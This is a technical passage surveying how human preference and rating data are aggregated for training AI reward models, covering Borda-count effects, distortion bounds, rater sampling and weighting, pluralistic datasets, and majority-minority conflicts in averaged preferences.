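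This happens because the logistic curve flattens. The first 2 units of preference raise the chance of choosing the preferred option from 50% to 88%, and the next 4 can add only 12 percentage points. If the minority's preference for Y grew from 6 units to 60, X would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

Less consistent raters would give a better result here. With β = 0.5, the two groups choose X 73% and 5% of the time, and X wins only 46% of comparisons. The choices then fall on a straighter part of the curve, where a stronger preference still noticeably changes how often a rater chooses X. If everyone were perfectly consistent, X would win 60% of comparisons, and the choices would not show how strong anyone's preference was.

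### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when it lacks information that influenced the choices, such as who made them. They proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a = average of P(a preferred to b) over the available answers b

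The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with, so the developer's choice of answers influences the ranking. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, V, to the example. The majority's utilities for X, Y and V are 2, 0 and −4, and the minority's are 0, 6 and 3. X still beats Y in 53% of their direct comparisons. But Y beats V 97% of the time and X beats V only 62% of the time, so Y's average win rate is 72% and X's is 57%. The reward model now ranks Y first, although no one's utilities for X or Y have changed.

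The extra answer happened to help in this example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model can put two answers in the wrong order even when, in every pair, most people choose the one with the higher mean utility. More generally, they proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The recovered order is correct under some conditions, for instance if individual departures from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

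Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the damage with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, but the few who need the grant need it badly. A chatbot trained on the users' pooled choices learns to leave the grant out. They accept that underweighting strong preferences can also be useful, since catering to the most extreme part of a population could be dangerous. They add that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count.

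Their own remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic that mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, using jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide distribution indicates to a developer that people or instructions conflict, but it does not recover the mean.

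### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable mean utility to the mean utility of what the method chooses. If each person's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, the means in the example are 1.2 for X and 2.4 for Y, so choosing X gives a ratio of 2.

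They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and every other answer a tiny positive utility. The sizes of the two groups make every comparison split evenly, so the data don't reveal which answer is special, although its mean utility is F times that of any other.

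Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most F². Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved an upper bound of 2F in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*.

| β | Choice of the best possible answer over the worst | Unavoidable (F) | Borda limit, 2025 (F²) | Borda limit, 2026 (2F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
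| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit improves on the older one only when β is above about 3.8. For large β it is also nearly the best possible, because Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the Borda count's distortion is close to β. They also showed that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves F exactly. This method searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average.

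Standard preference training does worse in this analysis because it also keeps the new model close to the model it started from. Suppose the comparison data mostly pit answers a and b against a popular answer c, which the starting model almost never writes. A reward model fitted to these data mainly learns how a and b do against c. It can score b above a because a tiny minority loves b, even though a has a much higher mean utility. Training cannot make c common, so the new model ends up favouring b over a. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer also pairs answers in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit.

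In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. In their analysis of a version of the training that caps the rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β times the logarithm of the mismatch, so a hundredfold mismatch contributes a factor of about 4.6. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. This is a good reason to collect comparisons of answers from the model in training rather than reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

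These are worst cases, and distortion in real populations can be much lower. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the result against held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group that did worst. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

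All of these results assume that people's utilities share a common scale, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Distortion is a ratio, so the scale needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 1 to every utility in the example changes no one's choices but lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.55. Brodkey and colleagues could measure distortion only because people had assigned numerical values to the coffees.

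### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, proposed a small change to reward-model training. Standard training fits rewards to how often each answer wins, while the sign estimator only maximises the number of comparisons in which the winning answer gets the higher reward. Counting correct comparisons gives a step function, which is hard to optimise, so in practice they use a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

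The team also showed that standard training gives less weight to confident people. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, training weights each person's utilities by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks a given answer. The weight is 0.105 for someone who picks one answer 88% of the time, but only 0.0025 at 99.8%.

The sign estimator recovers the order of mean utilities if individual utilities are symmetric around the mean, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. The majority in each pair then prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. The assumption is common in economics, but it fails when a small group cares far more than everyone else. In the example with X and Y, the majority is 3.2 units from the mean and the minority is 4.8 units from it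 on the other side. X wins 53% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks X first.

The sign estimator fails in the same way in the paper's introductory example, where 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly oppose it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however strong the opposition is. The example shows a flaw in standard training that the sign estimator does not fix.

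The measured gains come from a simulation that did not impose symmetry. It used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real Americans' answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five segments and trains a reward model for each, even though that method requires identifying which comparisons came from the same person.

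No human judged any of these pairs, and two personas' chances of preferring an answer differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The team calculated the "true" average by treating all personas as equally consistent, so the simulation cannot test whether that scale is fair. Aouad and colleagues guarantee that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it can take eight times as much data.

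### One reward function for each person

A developer could avoid pooling by asking each person for many comparisons and fitting a separate reward function. Gölz and colleagues point out that this recovers a person's utilities up to a constant if β is known. But the developer still has to combine the functions into one decision, and the choices do not determine a common unit. Three assumptions fit the choices in the example equally well:

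| Assumption | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally consistent | X by 2 | Y by 6 | Y by 1.2 |
| The minority is three times as consistent | X by 2 | Y by 2 | X by 0.4 |
| Everyone's gap between X and Y counts the same | X by 1 | Y by 1 | X by 0.2 |

The last row is range normalisation applied to two options, so it again requires choosing between equal range, equal variance and the other methods of sharing influence. Using each person's consistency as the unit is also a normalisation, and it gives more influence to people who choose consistently, whether they are careful or apply one crude rule.

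*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, reports a proof that developers cannot identify hidden types of rater from anonymous pairwise comparisons, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

Response time could add the missing information about strength. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at a distance b in favour of one option. The stronger the preference v, the faster the evidence drifts towards the boundary. The chance of choosing the preferred option follows the Bradley-Terry curve:

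P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2bv))

A person with b = 1 and v = 1 and a person with b = 2 and v = 0.5 both pick the preferred option 88% of the time. Under the model, the second person takes four times as long on average, so response times can distinguish a cautious person with a weak preference from a less cautious person with a stronger one.

The team's method estimates the average preference of anonymous people from one choice and one response time each. It worked well on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Using the choices alone left an error that more data did not remove. But with one choice per person, the method must assume that everyone has the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge amounts to assuming a common β. Response times are also harder to interpret for long chatbot answers, because someone with a strong preference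 may still take a long time to read them.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use response times, in their case to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples. They conclude that binary choices alone cannot identify the reward function, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer, which cannot invert the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model directly to one person's choices would recover the reward function, given enough varied pairs and a known β.

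### What scores add to rankings

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that raters' scores can contain useful information beyond their order even when raters use their scales in unknown ways, contrary to what many researchers believe. They assume that each item has a true value and that each rater turns it into a score through an increasing function of any shape, even one chosen by an adversary.

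In their simplest case there are two items and two raters, and each rater scores one item, assigned at random. Neither rater has compared anything, so rankings are useless and the best guess from them is a coin toss. Wang and Shah instead choose the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(difference between the scores)) ÷ 2

where w is any function that rises with the difference and stays between 0 and 1. They proved that this rule is right more than half of the time, whatever the items and the raters' functions.

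Raters A and B from the first section show why. A would score answer W at 10 and answer Z at 40, while B would score them at 50 and 80. Let w = d / (d + 50), where d is the difference between a rater's two scores.

| Assignment | Scores for W and Z | Item with the higher score | Chance that the rule picks Z as more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores W, B scores Z | 10 and 80 | Z | 79% |
| A scores Z, B scores W | 50 and 40 | W | 42% |

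The rule is right 60% of the time on average, whereas always trusting the higher score would be right only half of the time. The score for Z minus the score for W is 70 in one assignment and −10 in the other. The sum of these differences must be positive because both raters score Z above W. A misleading difference in one assignment is therefore smaller in magnitude than the correct difference in the other, and the rule gives it less weight.

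The randomness is essential, because Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule beats a coin toss in every case. They proved that comparing means or medians doesn't either, however many raters score each item. They also extended the result to longer rankings in which each rater scores a pair of items. If all true orders are equally likely, a rule that uses both scores and rankings recovers the exact order more often than any rule that uses rankings alone.

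The guarantee requires giving up some accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with one version of the rule, the error rate was about 9% lower than a coin toss's when one rater was biased, and about 25% lower when both were perfectly calibrated, although trusting the higher score would have made no errors in the second case. The theorem shows that a developer who has scores should not throw away everything but their order. It does not show that a developer should prefer ratings to comparisons, because under the same assumptions, asking either rater to compare both items would settle the order at once.

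Wang and Shah intend their result for peer review and careful laboratory tests, and warn that scores from quick online tasks may contradict the rater's own rankings. They also assume that all raters agree on the true order, so the result does not address disagreements about values.

### Ratings and preferences over the same prompts

The choice also depends on which data produce better reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison with matched data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters scored two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The team used the same language model to train reward models on each kind of data, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two answers.

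| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1. Ratings and preferences were about equally useful, as long as training used the strength of the preferences. They also contained different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

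The experiment provides little evidence about raters who disagree, because the team removed most disagreement before training. It kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely and the 22% with no clear overall preference. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 to 0.878. The same people also gave ratings and preferences in one sitting, so their ratings may have influenced their preferences.

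The reward models differed more in what their scores mean. The model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that these can be compared only with scores for other answers to the same prompt. A developer therefore can't apply a fixed cut-off to them, as they could to scores from the model trained on ratings.

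*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives another reason to collect numbers. It proves that comparisons of answers cannot in general identify the model people would like best. A new version of a model may correct a factual error in one answer and spoil the style of another, and comparisons do not reveal which change matters more. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of answer quality in terms of what people would pay. Adding these judgements to training gave better results than comparisons alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Money provides a common unit, but the same sum usually matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one, so averaging the amounts would give wealthier raters more influence.

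## Who takes part and what it changes in the trained model

Answer formats and statistical corrections cannot supply the judgement of people the developer didn't ask. The developer decides whom to recruit, how much weight to give each person's answers, and whether participants can change the questions. These decisions are separate, so a developer could recruit a perfect cross-section of a country and still ask everyone to choose between four answers that none of them like.

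### Recruitment and weighting

Selection bias arises when the people who take part differ from the wider population in ways that affect their answers. Suppose 20% of a country belongs to group G. Members of G would score the harm of a post at 80 out of 100 on average, and everyone else at 40, so the country's average would be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. If only five of a developer's 100 raters belong to G, the raters' expected average is 42. A system that blocks posts scoring above 45 would allow the post based on the raters' average but block it based on the country's.

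Weighting can correct the average. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 for members of G and 80 ÷ 95 = 0.84 for everyone else. This returns the expected average to 48, but the estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on five people. The table assumes scores within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points.

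| Members of G among 100 raters | Unweighted average | Weight of each member | Standard error of weighted average | Proportional sample with the same precision | Standard error of G's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 1 | 2.5 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 42 | 4 | 3.0 | 68 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 10 | 4.1 | 38 | 17.7 |

Because the sample has only two members of G, the weighted average is no more precise than one from 38 proportionally recruited raters. If one of the two changes a score from 0 to 100, the country's average rises by 10 points. Weighting also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about G's own average. A developer who wants to compare groups should therefore recruit extra members of small groups, then give them less weight when calculating the overall average.

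Weighting assumes that the members of a group who take part resemble those who don't. If the members of G who do paid online work would score the post at 60 instead of 80, the weighted average is only 44 and the post gets through again. Analysts can also weight only by characteristics they have recorded and have population figures for, such as age or education.

Another option is to give every group the same weight, whatever its size. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate each group's opinions, then compared equal weights with population weights in predicting how people in 131 countries answered survey questions. Equal weights gave slightly more accurate predictions with all four models tested. However, the models' errors were larger for groups with larger population weights, and those weights were rough because the team calculated them as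 if characteristics such as religion and ethnicity were unrelated. The result is therefore not a reason to weight human raters equally.

### What recent datasets sampled

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The team matched its British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate country studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate their regions. Participants had to speak English, and the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

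Unusually, PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, though the team asked them to hold some conversations about their values and others about controversial subjects. Letting participants choose their questions makes groups harder to compare, because their scores may differ only as a result of asking about different things. Kirk and colleagues found some significant links between people's identities and their topics, although people from varied backgrounds raised each topic.

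PluriHarms has the opposite design, in which all 100 raters, also from Prolific, scored the same 150 requests, so differences between raters cannot come from different items. Li and colleagues found that features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in the 15,000 harm ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not among the selected predictors, although race and sexual orientation slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

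These 15,000 ratings provide less evidence about traits than their number suggests, because they come from only 100 people. The model behind the 2.3% had no baseline for each rater, unlike the one Maurer and colleagues used for harmful language. By chance, 13 meaningless traits would explain about 13% of the variation between 100 raters' averages. If that variation made up a fifth of the total, the meaningless traits would explain 2.6% of the total, slightly more than the 2.3% that the real traits explained. Li and colleagues call their 2.3% a systematic signal, but it needs confirmation with more people.

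Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and for each prompt chose one of four answers in a local language. The researchers selected three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

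The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model score on each.

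Some of the spread in people's scores may come from indecision. Each person made only about seven choices on each dimension, so people who picked at random among the three selected answers would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the study's 0-to-1 scale. Some would look traditional or secular by chance. Indecision would not explain why the models' scores lie to one side of the human average.

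### Diverse raters, similar answers

When a language model writes the answers for raters to compare, it usually writes each one independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named no particular values.

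To see whether this matters for training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. They fine-tuned models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the new models' answers with those of the original models. Models trained on choices between PRISM's own answers won only about half of the comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing. Models trained on choices between the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90%.

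GPT-4o both made the training choices and judged the results, so the high win rates do not show that the models learned what people with traditional values want. But GPT-4o was the judge in every condition, so comparing the conditions still shows that the range of answers limits what a model can learn.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 raters come from the same five countries as the survey but are a separate sample, hired through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt, which they cannot do with PRISM.

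### Group differences in the ratings of Ali and colleagues

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, traced differences between groups of raters into the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings (1,095 × 5 × 5).

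All 1,761 answers responded to prompts related to gender. The team generated them with a language model that had no safety filtering, sometimes instructing it to answer as, for example, a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. An average of 3.1 people judged each answer.

Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, from a model fitted after the team merged the five response options into three. The last column shows the effect of each change when the comparison group has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer has the quality being rated.

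| Group (comparison group) | Quality | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men (women) | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black (white) | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black (white) | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 (18–30) | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

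These were the only significant differences among the 70 the team tested, and three or four should appear by chance. The results for stereotypical bias, for age, and for Black participants' ratings of sensitivity would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the gender difference in toxicity (p = 0.002) would not. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

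Ali and colleagues also stress that raters disagreed on 85.3% of the answers. They counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, including "agree" against "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups used for training, which is well above chance but far from consensus.

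### Models trained on one group's ratings

The team fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of different groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' new answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

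Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the model's toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised its emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. Training on ratings of one quality did not significantly affect the other.

GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard, and a model that reflects what Black raters value could score lower on it. The scores therefore don't show that training on ratings from Black or conservative people makes models less emotionally aware. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but their judgments can't replace those of Black or conservative raters. The team could have asked Black and white raters to compare the two models' answers.

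The differences may also come from which answers each group rated. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, enough to cover about a third of the 1,761 answers. An equally large set of ratings from white participants would cover a largely different third, so the two models learned from different answers as well as from different people. The effects were consistent across the seven models, but all seven trained on the same sets of ratings, so this consistency does not rule out chance differences in who rated which answers. Splitting raters into random groups of the same size and training a model on each would show how much the models differ by chance.

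Differences in how severely people rate may also play a part. Each person rated five random items, so very few would have judged two answers to the same prompt. Most training pairs therefore seem to compare scores from two different people, and an answer could win because its rater was more lenient. Asking each person to compare two answers directly would have prevented this.

### Scale length and disagreement

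Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings before training. They report that training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than training on a yes-or-no scale (by 0.242 against 0.198), with a three-point scale in between (0.225). Every participant had answered on five points, and the team created the shorter scales afterwards by merging options. For the yes-or-no version, they also dropped all neutral ratings. The experiment therefore shows that discarding detail from existing ratings can make training less effective, but it did not test how people would have answered a shorter question.

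Their best-known result is that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did.

| Ratings used | Labels before pairing | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The amount of data could explain much of the pattern, because keeping all ratings gave the model about three times as many labels as a majority vote, and the unanimous set was tiny. But data volume cannot explain the whole pattern, because averaging did almost as well as keeping all ratings even though, like the majority vote, it left only one label per answer.

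Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, however. If one person strongly disagrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly agrees, the average is neutral. Averaging probably helps instead because it uses all the ratings and evens out some of their noise. A majority vote with about three raters and five options often produces a tie, which the team broke at random. This would explain why the majority vote did little better than choosing one rater at random.

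To isolate the value of disagreement, the team could have compared training sets with equal numbers of labels, for example by repeating each majority label as often as there were raters. It would also have needed a measure other than toxicity, because a model that gave everyone the same bland refusal would score well without reflecting more points of view. The results therefore do not establish the team's conclusion that inclusive approaches make models safer.

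A last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards each answer by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same prompt. When the team trained for both emotional awareness and low toxicity, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This difference is much larger than any between demographic groups. All these experiments used prompts about gender and models with weakened or absent safety training, so the effects may differ in size on other topics or in commercial chatbots.

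### Demographic groups or clusters of judgement

Grouping raters by gender, race or politics assumes that these characteristics capture the important disagreements. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A language model wrote a short description of a person's values based on some of their ratings. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. They measured how much each kind of information about a rater improved these predictions.

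Demographic information usually did little to improve the model's predictions, even when the model received all of it at once. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys in which political affiliation was highly predictive. The written descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarised.

The team then sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared description. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, two clusters predicted ratings better than grouping people by country. In a hate speech dataset, four clusters did better than grouping by religiosity, and in OpinionQA, four did better than grouping by political ideology. In each case, the team compared the clusters with the most predictive single demographic characteristic and used no more clusters than that characteristic had categories.

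The comparison favours clusters because the method assigns people to them using some of their own ratings. A person's past ratings will often predict their next one better than their age or country does, even if those ratings reflect only how the person uses the scale. The two DICES clusters differ mainly in overall sensitivity, with one described as having "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other as sensitive to potential harm. The clusters may therefore reflect how severely people rate as well as what they value.

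Clusters sometimes match demographic groups. In OpinionQA, one cluster was mostly liberal and another almost entirely conservative, although the method used no information about politics. But the four DICES clusters had almost the same mix of all the recorded demographic groups. So grouping people by demographics can work well for political questions and poorly for judging whether a chatbot is offensive.

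Developers still need demographic information because they cannot recruit by cluster before people have rated anything, and no census records how common each cluster is. The clustering method also minimises total prediction error, so it is unlikely to give one of four clusters to a small minority with a distinctive objection. Sorensen and colleagues themselves recommend collecting demographics to check for unfair treatment and ensure representation. A developer can recruit by demographic group, cluster the ratings afterwards, and then check whether any group's objections have disappeared.

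### Who can change the questions

People can take part without having a say in what the developer asks. In the 2025 exercise on its Model Spec, OpenAI chose the prompts, and each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them. For each prompt, the company generated three answers meant to cover different realistic opinions, which reduces the problem of similar answers, and added one from GPT-4o. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria for a good answer.

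OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the resulting proposals against safety policy and product plans, and the company says it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules. It acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias, and that the automated steps may weaken the legitimacy of the process. OpenAI elsewhere describes such exercises as helping to "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but participants in this one only influenced a document that the company still controlled. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, by contrast, members of the public wrote principles themselves.

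Limited influence of this kind is common. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 research projects that involved the public or other affected people in designing AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them.

| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
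| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input on the model, its objective or its cut-offs | 8 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the review team selected projects. It searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, so a community that rejected a system from the outset would probably not appear. The review also depends on what the papers reported. Even so, the interviews support the general picture. One practitioner said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Another admitted that their team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those the system was supposed to benefit. Interviewees blamed short deadlines, funding and targets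 set by management.

In *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring*, Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2026) say the review found that 5% of projects let participants rule out AI, but the review's figure is zero. They propose a procedure in which participants first describe their own work and who holds authority in it, then sort possible uses of AI into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The result includes any disagreements they cannot resolve. Their only example is an imagined case about university grading, and they acknowledge that the procedure works only if the organisation is willing to let people contest whether to use AI at all.

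## Combining judgements when groups disagree

Even if a developer recruits a perfectly representative sample of a country, puts everyone's answers on one scale and counts each person once, the aggregation rule may still give a minority less influence than its size suggests. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that equal weighting, protecting the worst-off group and random choice encode different normative priorities. The differences are easiest to see when two groups want different things from one system.

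### Averaging preferences in the Moral Machine

On the Moral Machine website, millions of visitors judged what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid an accident. In each dilemma they chose between two outcomes, such as hitting a barrier and killing several young passengers, or hitting two elderly pedestrians. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the answers of 1.3 million people to propose a way of automating such decisions.

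The proposal describes each outcome by a list of features, x, such as the number of pedestrians who die. An algorithm uses each person's choices to estimate their preference vector, θ, which contains one weight for each feature. An outcome's score for that person is θ · x, the sum of each feature times its weight. The proposal then averages everyone's vectors, and the car chooses the outcome that scores higher under the average.

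### A 30% minority's share of disputes

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this average in a simple conflict where everyone in the minority has one preference vector and everyone in the majority has another. All vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by using larger numbers. They calculated how often the average agrees with the minority when the two groups disagree.

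The result depends on the angle between the vectors. A person who compares two outcomes prefers the first if the difference between their features points less than 90 degrees away from the person's vector. If these differences point in all directions equally often, two people whose vectors are d degrees apart disagree about d/180 of all comparisons. The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it disagrees with the majority, it agrees with the minority. Therefore

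minority's share of disputes = angle from majority to average ÷ angle from majority to minority

Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and the vectors are 90 degrees apart. With the majority at (1, 0) and the minority at (0, 1), the average is (0.7, 0.3). Its angle from the majority is arctan(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 23.2 degrees, so the minority prevails in 23.2 ÷ 90 = 26% of disputes. If the vectors are 150 degrees apart, the minority is at (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15). The average is then 18.8 degrees from the majority, so the minority prevails in 18.8 ÷ 150 = 12.5% of disputes.

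The shortfall comes from the weights. The minority wins a dispute only if the gap between the two outcomes' scores is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large for the minority as for the majority. The sizes of the two groups' gaps become more similar as the groups approach complete opposition (180 degrees), where the gaps are always equal and the minority never wins.

The minority wins the disputes that matter much more to it than to the majority, which is also the best argument for averaging. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that following the average vector maximises total welfare when preferences have this form. Feffer and colleagues count all disputes equally, which a utilitarian would not do. But the utilitarian defence works only if the lengths of the vectors measure strength of preference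 in a common unit. Setting every length to 1 is one more normalisation. If the minority's vector were twice as long, the minority would win 45% of disputes instead of 26% when the two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart.

### Strategic reports

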